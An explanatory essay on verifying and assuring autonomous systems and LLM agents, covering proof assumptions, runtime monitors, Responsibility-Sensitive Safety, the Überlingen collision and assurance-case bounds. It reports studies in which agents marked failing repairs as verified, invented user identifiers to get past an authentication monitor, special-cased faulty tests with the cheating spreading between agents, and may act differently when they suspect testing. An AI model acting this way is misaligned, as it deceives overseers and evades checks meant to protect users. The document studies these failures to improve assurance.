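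The proof assumes that each language-model step achieves its stated result when its preconditions hold, an assumption called LLMExec. The formal version is weaker, requiring only that the step *can* achieve the result. In both versions, the language model is outside the proof, as the street was for the driverless car, and the engineer has to assume how it will behave. The assumption sometimes fails. In one run, the agent treated a repair as verified while tests were still failing.

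Lean4Agent looks for such failures by checking the annotations against what happened in a run. The 12 workflows in the main experiments had 1,460 annotations. Lean or an external program could check 1,302 of them, and the other 158 needed a language model's judgment, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a repair was complete. The researchers reviewed all the annotations by hand and found 36 errors. Correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

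| Test, averaged over five language models | Workflows that passed verification | Workflows that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

Each figure comes from only three workflows, so the ones that passed may also have been better in other ways. More direct evidence comes from a repair experiment, in which fixing the missing access to earlier steps in one failing workflow raised its success rate with GPT-5.2 from 52% to 62%. Still, the verified workflows failed on about 42% of the programming problems. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that the steps fit together, not that each one succeeds.

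### Plans, code and running behavior

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies, classifies methods by what they check and when. The methods in fifteen of the studies check something before the agent acts, those in eight check while it acts, and those in six check afterward. The rest have no fixed time for checking.

| Method | What it checks | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | a finite model of the plan | before | long plans produce too many states |
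| Static analysis | a workflow graph or code | before | cannot cover plans that the agent makes up as it goes |
| Theorem proving, as in VeriGuard | the code of a program or policy | before | proves only what the formal conditions state |
| Runtime monitoring, as in AgentSpec | each action or a short sequence | during | cannot assess actions the agent has not yet chosen |
| A language model as judge | usually a finished run | mostly after | gives no formal guarantee |

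Methods that work before the agent acts need a formal statement of the task or rule, and language models often get the meaning wrong when they write one. In one benchmark that the survey cites, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

Monitoring has a different weakness. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. An invented account number can have the right type, and none of the seven systems whose coverage the survey compares fully checks whether such identifiers are genuine. The study used only two fairly small open models and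 nobody has replicated its figures, so the survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating, as it does six of the other eight main claims it assesses.

### A test setting is also an environment model

Developers who cannot prove a property usually test the agent in a simulated workplace. The simulation is an environment model, and it is almost always an under-approximation because it contains only the situations someone thought to generate.

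Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, try to make this model more systematic. They first define an agent's "operational envelope": its permitted actions, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties and regulations it must obey, and how independently it may act. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules. In a trial covering finance, insurance and healthcare, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on the researchers' list, leaving more than half untested. Scenarios built around imaginary users covered 33.1%. The method's advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

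Simulation can still find faults that ordinary operation hides. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, without letting its decisions take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation showed that the cause was a conversion rule that removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A name without its accents is still valid text, so a type check would have accepted it.

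The agent may also behave differently in a test than in deployment, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

### Which uncertainty software removes

Software removes most of the uncertainty about parameters, one of Seshia's three kinds of uncertainty. A refund of $127 is exactly $127, with no measurement error, and software has no equivalent of a slippery floor. Some parameters still vary, such as how long a response takes or how many requests arrive at once.

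Software removes uncertainty about dynamics only where an engineer can combine the check and the action into one step, as in a payment service with its own database. An agent on a live website has to check first and act afterward, and customers, employees and other agents may change what it has read in between.

Even in a software environment, engineers cannot be sure that their model includes every relevant variable. They can list every tool and argument, and for a narrow tool they may be able to list every direct effect. They cannot list every direct effect of a tool that runs arbitrary code, and a list of tools omits facts about the physical world, such as whether a box in a warehouse is empty.

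## Can people and other agents be modeled well enough?

The refund agent paid twice because its engineers had not modeled the support worker who had already settled the request. People are harder to model than a box sliding on a wet floor because they have aims, respond to the agent, and change their habits once it is in use.

Dalrymple and colleagues warned that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars. If the cars always brake, a driver waiting to merge has a reason to edge forward. People also react to driverless cars out of confusion. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that people judge what a vehicle will do mainly from its motion. If a vehicle brakes inconsistently or accelerates abruptly, people may hesitate or react unpredictably, even if it obeys every traffic rule.

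A model of people may be accurate for one agent and wrong for the next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, illustrate this with a simulator that predicts a driving program's accident probability to within one in a billion. Engineers then replace the program with one that has a one-in-100-million chance of making an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that confusion, because the old program never caused it.

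### Four ways to model other people

| Model of other people | What a proof guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| They can do anything | the property holds whatever they do | in traffic, it can prove almost nothing useful |
| They stay within stated rules | the property holds while everyone stays within the rules | someone breaks a rule |
| They behave as in past data | the chance of harm is below some bound, for people like those in the data | people respond differently to the new agent |
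| They are players in a game | the agent has a good reply to every move the game allows | someone makes a move outside the game, or wants something the modeler did not expect |

The "anything" model works for the refund agent's gate, but in dense traffic it makes a collision nearly always possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car would have to stay in the parking lot to avoid every situation where others might hit it.

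Learning a model from data takes a lot of data. By one estimate, showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles. Because other drivers respond to the car, engineers would have to repeat the driving after any change to the car's planning software.

The proofs about two independent pilots in ACAS X treat the other pilot as a player who may make any maneuver within fixed limits. A modeler can assume more by giving the other player a goal, such as avoiding a crash. An autonomous car can then rely on other drivers to brake, but the proof does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep.

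### A safe distance from the car in front

The best-known model bounded by rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company owned by Intel. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
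4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the required gap between two cars driving in the same direction is

distance = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v and the front car at w. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a in that time, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

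Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 kilometers per hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 meters before it brakes and 55.125 meters while braking. The front car needs 25 meters to stop, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 meters.

The proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes too small, it brakes as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It therefore never hits the front car, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to other traffic and conclude that if everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

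However, the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 meters, and a rear car braking at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 6.3 m/s. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can. Designers could set B to infinity, which treats every car ahead as already stopped. The required gap would then be 65 meters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not flow normally.

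Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a required distance of zero because the car stops well short of the truck's final position. But the car is faster than the truck for the first 1.25 seconds and needs almost 1.9 meters to avoid hitting it in that time. The original proof assumes that the rear vehicle brakes less hard than the front one, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula.

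### What may a car reasonably expect?

Someone has to choose values such as B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do it, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the choice as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published the standard IEEE 2846 to give designers a common basis for such choices. For each driving scenario it covers, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that designers must consider. When one car follows another, for example, they must consider how hard the car in front may brake. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating values for these assumptions. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

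The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, meaning behavior that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took values from almost three hours of drone video of a German university campus. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the lead vehicle's hardest braking was about 2 m/s². If a designer used that value for B in the example above, the original formula would require no gap. Three hours of ordinary driving may not include an emergency stop, so the hardest braking observed is a poor estimate of the hardest braking possible.

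Their value for pedestrians walking beside the road has a different problem, which is that it covers only people whose paths are not expected to cross the car's. None of the 4,416 moved toward the car at more than 0.22 m/s. If that limit held, the city car from the second view could pass half a meter from a pedestrian at full speed, because the pedestrian would move at most 46 centimeters in the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop. But pedestrians who step into the road belong to a separate scenario, so the limit is little help in predicting whether someone on the sidewalk will do so.

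### Is avoiding blame the same as being safe?

Critics objected that RSS is better at settling who is to blame for a crash than at preventing one. EE Times, a trade publication, reported that observers were asking whether safety and assigning fault are the same thing. Mobileye's publicity encouraged the question, because a press release from Intel described cars that stay within a framework defined as safe "according to clear definitions of fault".

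The worked example supports the objection. If the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, that driver has exceeded B and is responsible under RSS for being hit from behind. The crash happens even though the rear car followed all the basic rules.

Mobileye's chief executive replied in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) that good judgment includes avoiding accidents, not just blame. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not hit another that has run a red light and is blocking the junction. The fifth rule also requires a car to prevent a crash that would be someone else's fault, even if it has to cross a solid line. In the example, the rear car would avoid the crash by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, so it must brake that hard if it can.

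This reply answers the criticism that RSS permits avoidable crashes, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid them, because it applies only when a safe escape exists and the car plans its escape assuming the other driver will carry on as before. Shashua also reports that RSS could handle all 37 types of crash in a US government study, which together covered 99.4% of 6 million crashes. This is evidence that RSS assigns blame sensibly, but it doesn't show that cars using RSS would crash less often.

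### Two crews, two instructions

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which told the Tu-154 crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend. Paired advisories like these work only if both crews obey.

According to the journalist David Learmount's account of the flight recorder data, an air traffic controller had told the Tu-154 crew to descend, and they were already descending when they received a TCAS advisory to climb. They continued to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the advisory, repeated the instruction. The crew also ignored a later advisory to climb faster. The 757 crew had immediately followed their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending.

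FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators as saying that the only procedure TCAS allows after an advisory is to follow it, so clear instructions to crews are essential. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, US regulations told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but international rules did not address conflicts between the two. Seventeen months before the DHL and Bashkirskie collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had almost collided in very similar circumstances.

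The Tu-154 crew followed an instruction from the controller, whom pilots normally obey, so their behavior was not erratic. Designers could have found this danger without predicting the crew's choice, by using a model in which the Tu-154 could follow either the controller or TCAS and the 757 could either descend or stay level. Of the four combinations, only the one that occurred sends both aircraft in the same direction.

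### Cheating that spreads

Three studies from late 2026 ran the same software agents thousands of times and found that agents often behave differently in groups. Agents may therefore be hard to model, even though they are easier than pilots to test repeatedly.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it.

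| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

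Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent worked well before a cheat had been accepted but poorly afterward. With the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabeled, and 82% cheated when it showed the cheat as accepted.

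Agents may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, but it also showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. All the tasks were programming problems of this kind, so the results may not apply to other work. Cheating did not always persist, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, both had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The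 researchers measured which goal the single agent and the team sacrificed.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results in one task therefore did not predict its teams' results in another.

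Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams less often ran the complete program on real data, and less often fixed the problem when they found missed patients. These differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

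*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. It uses 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In each scenario, it compares one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could message one another.

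| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging software changes | value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams often failed because an agent placed the order before reading its messages. Across four models, someone had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed orders, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%.

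Separate agents did not always do worse. With stricter booking instructions, the clinic teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the coordinator did without those instructions. But each setting needed a different remedy. Paliskara and colleagues also caution that agents that meet by chance may have no leader or common instructions.

### From one agent to many

These results show how hard it is to establish the premises of the assume-guarantee rule, though they do not refute the rule itself. The rule requires one component to keep its guarantee in any environment, but testing an agent alone covers only environments without other agents.

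Suppose ten agents each cheat 7% of the time when tested alone. If they act independently, the expected number of cheats per round is 0.7, and there is a 52% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round. If that cheat is accepted, and the other agents see it and respond as Vaid's agents did, the expected number of cheats in the second round is about five.

The sepsis task has a different problem, because no single programmer's module has the property "catches 95% of cases". Each module can meet its own specification while the complete program misses too many patients. An engineer would have to derive the modules' specifications from the overall goal and prove that the specifications together imply that goal.

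Guarantees that do not depend on how an agent decides are easier to combine. In the personal-assistant setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocked an order until the agent placing it had read its messages. An engineer could prove that no agent ever orders with unread messages, however many agents there are and whatever they learn from one another. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts with this check, 73% honored the request, compared with 46% without it, and the other 27% failed to honor it even though the agent had read the message.

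## What an assurance case can claim when assumptions may fail

Anyone approving an agent for use needs a claim about how it behaves in the real world, and a proof supports that claim only while the proof's assumptions hold. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence that can include proofs, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, *ACCESS* (2024) describes an assurance case for an underwater vehicle that includes formal verification of its safety controller.

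Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification means a system legally counts as "safe enough", not that nothing can go wrong. An assurance case can therefore include a proof that depends on assumptions, provided someone can say how often those assumptions fail.

### From a proof to a bound

Harm can occur while the assumptions hold or while at least one has failed:

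P(harm) = P(harm and assumptions hold) + P(harm and an assumption fails)

If the proof rules out harm while the assumptions hold, the first term is zero. The second cannot exceed the chance that an assumption fails, so

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails)

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues prove a version of this for programs that estimate the chance that the assumptions hold. If such a program never overestimates that chance by more than 5 percentage points, it never overestimates the chance of safety by more than 5 points either.

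Engineers can add the failure rates of separate assumptions. Ten assumptions that each fail once per 10,000 hours together fail at most once per 1,000 hours, even if some failures have the same cause. Multiplying probabilities is riskier because it assumes the failures are independent. Two backup sensors that are each blind 1% of the time are both blind 0.01% of the time if they fail independently, but up to 1% of the time if fog blinds both. Ruchkin and colleagues also warn that treating assumptions as independent may underestimate the risk when their failures share a cause.

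A monitor and a fallback lower the bound. Let λ be the rate at which assumptions fail, c the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and f the share of those in which the fallback fails. Harm then requires either a missed failure or a caught one followed by a failed fallback:

harm rate ≤ λ[(1 − c) + cf]

Suppose a warehouse robot's assumptions fail once per 1,000 hours, its monitor catches 90% of those failures in time, and its fallback fails 1% of the time. The bound on harmful events is then 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109 per hour, or about 1.1 per 10,000 hours, compared with 10 per 10,000 hours without the monitor.

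| Change to the example | Bound on harmful events per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 |
| The fallback never fails | 1.00 |
| The monitor catches 99% of failures | 0.20 |
| The fallback fails half the time, because whatever broke the assumption also affects it | 5.5 |

Most of the remaining risk comes from failures that the monitor misses, so a better fallback would barely reduce it. But the 1% figure has to come from tests in the conditions where assumptions fail, such as a wet floor.

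The formula also omits false alarms, which is correct only if the proof covers use of the fallback when nothing is wrong. If it doesn't, and the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours, a fallback that fails 1% of the time could add one harmful event per 10,000 hours and nearly double the total.

### The same claim from testing alone

Engineers could instead run the robot and count harmful events. In such a test, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no harmful events would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). At a rate of 0.000109 per hour, the chance of n harm-free hours is about e^(−0.000109n), which falls to 5% when n is about 27,500. That would take one robot just over three years of continuous operation. One harmful event during the test would raise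 the required total to about 43,500 hours.

Operating hours count as evidence only if they resemble future use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how much confidence a failure-free record can guarantee if successive results may not be independent. The guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls toward zero as the record grows, because a long run of easy conditions can also explain a very long failure-free record. They say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment.

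### What the proof buys

With the proof, engineers can test three smaller claims instead. The table shows how much evidence would give 95% confidence in all three together.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Assumptions fail at most once per 1,000 hours | 4,100 hours of operation |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of failures in time | 39 staged failures |
| The fallback fails at most 1% of the time | 408 staged trials |

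This is far less than 27,500 hours, and engineers can stage most of the trials. With the proof, they need to examine a list of assumptions, a monitor and a fallback rather than everything the robot might do.

But it provides no evidence for the list. The 4,100 hours count only if observers would have noticed any assumption that failed. Engineers can stage only the failures they have thought of, so if nobody has thought of glass doors, none of the 39 staged failures will involve one.

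A proof can also shorten the testing of the whole system by giving assessors confidence beforehand. Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that an autonomous car is as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation gives 275 million. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million are enough, but if the assessor is only 10% confident, 476 million are needed. For the warehouse robot, the same method gives about 6,900 hours at 90% prior confidence and about 47,600 hours at 10%.

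Zhao and colleagues would base this prior confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to have no safety faults. Hardly anyone has kept such a record for agents in open environments.

### Evidence for the assumptions

Field data can show how fast people walk in a particular warehouse or how often its floor is wet, but the data are less useful elsewhere. Suppose the car from the previous example has driven its 69 million miles in one city. An assessor who is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles there. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first city required.

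Monitor logs omit the failures that the monitor missed, so they don't show how often assumptions failed. Nine correct alarms in 10,000 hours could mean that assumptions failed ten times and the monitor missed one failure, which gives the bound of 1.09. They could also mean that assumptions failed 90 times and the monitor missed 81 failures, which gives a bound of about 81. Only an independent record, from other sensors or human observers, can distinguish the two cases.

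Logs should also record the kind of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene needlessly. In one of their cases, restoring confidence after a single failure takes about 1,000 times as much failure-free operation when the analysis distinguishes the two kinds of failure as when it combines them.

*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, not how likely a failure is. Ruchkin and colleagues built monitors that estimate probabilities and tested them on a car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle. When they multiplied the estimates for two assumptions, the product differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 11 to 13 percentage points on average. An agent could use such an estimate to decide when to slow down, but it is far too rough to support a claim about one event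 in 10,000 hours.

Experiments on sensors can test the most common assumption in proofs about motion. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) drove a simulated car toward an obstacle 500 times and recorded whether its camera software detected the obstacle at each distance. They used the 181,000 readings to model the detector in a calculation about emergency braking. For comparison, they ran 500 braking tests, 330 of which ended in a crash.

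The model allows for sampling error and for changes in detection within each band of distances. Its predicted range of safety probabilities always contained the range estimated from the braking tests. A simpler model that used only the best estimate for each band never gave a range containing the true probability. The experiment used one obstacle, a red Toyota Prius, so it provides little evidence of how well the software detects anything else.

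Finding no errors in testing can be misleading too. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses test images to model the taxiing network from the third view. In those images, the network never mistook a plane in the far-left zone for one right of the center line, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But only 398 of the images came from that zone, and finding no errors in them is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.75%.

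### Limiting where the agent may go

Sometimes engineers can make an assumption true instead of measuring how often it holds. If a proof assumes good grip, operators can keep the robot out of the loading bay where rain blows in. If it assumes nothing moves faster than 1 m/s, they can close an aisle to people while the robot works there.

Verification can help set these limits. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) suggests calculating the range of environmental conditions in which a system is provably safe and using it to specify the operational design domain. A separate sensor can then check that the system stays within that range. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a check of this kind that detects low light or haze for vision software trained in good visibility. The check works only for conditions that engineers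 already know are harmful.

Every limit adds the assumption that the agent stays within it. This is easy to believe when a locked gate enforces the limit, but less so when the limit is a boundary on the robot's own map, because an error in the robot's estimate of its position can let it cross the boundary without triggering an alarm.

### Keeping the argument current

Evidence can become invalid after deployment even if the agent remains safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a shift in the data that does no immediate harm but invalidates the measurements behind a monitor's threshold. It recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid.

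*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify the following for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the alarm. It also recommends watching for gradual decline. For example, if a robot must be able to decelerate at 2 m/s² and its measured maximum deceleration falls from 2.6 to 2.3 m/s² over several months, its safety margin has halved even though the assumption still holds.

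*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers an agent's design, operation and updates. The researchers have built only the design stage, in which software turns verification results into a diagram of claims and supporting evidence. During operation, a monitor would reopen a claim if its assumption failed or confidence in it dropped below a threshold, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence in an order based on cost and importance for safety.

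The case study is a robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. One tool proves that the safety controller never gets stuck, and another calculates the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. A plug-in reruns the second tool and rewrites the argument whenever someone saves the file of required properties.

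This prevents copying errors, but the argument still depends on the model's accuracy. The model gives each move a 1% chance of ending in a forbidden zone, which comes to 3.9% over four moves. The 1% figure was assumed for an illustrative scenario. It is in a different file from the properties, so correcting it would not by itself trigger an update.

One of the published formulas is also wrong. It is described as meaning that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode, but it requires the robot to encounter such radiation while in that mode on every mission. In more than 70% of the model's missions, the robot never encounters such radiation, so the formula is false however well the controller works. Somebody still has to check that each formula matches its description.

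Fisher and Dennis, who helped to develop the first view, also contributed to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, engineers lack a way to tell whether an agent has left its operating conditions or has a model that describes those conditions wrongly. The remedies differ. A robot that skids because it has strayed into the loading bay should go back, but if it skids on its usual floor, its model needs correcting.

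Leahy and colleagues add that a monitor can detect weaker braking but cannot choose whether to brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. Engineers also need something like an operational design domain for places less regular than roads, such as homes. Eventually, an agent might judge whether a change has weakened its verification, or even redo the verification. Someone would then have to verify the part of the agent that does this.

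### Exact numbers and small areas

A figure such as 1.09 is less precise than it looks because its inputs are estimates. If the monitor's catch rate could be between 80% and 95%, the bound ranges from 0.6 to 2.1 harmful events per 10,000 hours. An assurance case that gives this range and identifies the catch rate as its main cause is more useful than one that reports only 1.09.

The word "verified" can create the same false confidence even when no number accompanies it. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) expresses serious concern about advertising a critical system as reliable because it has been verified, and suggests that knowingly misleading claims should perhaps be a crime.

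Designers can avoid overclaiming by making the assumptions very strict, but the guarantee may then hardly ever apply. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of a proof that assumes perfectly accurate measurements, which real systems almost never have. In the taxiing study, a check on the network's reliability rejected 17.9% of images. In the model, the plane can try again and each attempt is independent, so three rejections in a row have a probability of only 0.6%, although in fog every attempt might fail.

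A narrow guarantee can also leave people less safe overall. Suppose the warehouse robot causes five harmful events per 10,000 hours wherever its guarantee does not apply.

| Guarantee | Share of working hours covered | Harmful events per 10,000 hours while covered | Harmful events per 10,000 hours overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Looser | 90% | 1.09 | 1.5 |

The looser guarantee prevents more harm than the strict one, despite its weaker bound. If the robot stays switched off whenever its guarantee does not apply, the strict guarantee prevents more harm, but under it the robot does only a fifth of the work. An assurance case should therefore include how much of the intended use its guarantee covers and what the agent does the rest of the time.
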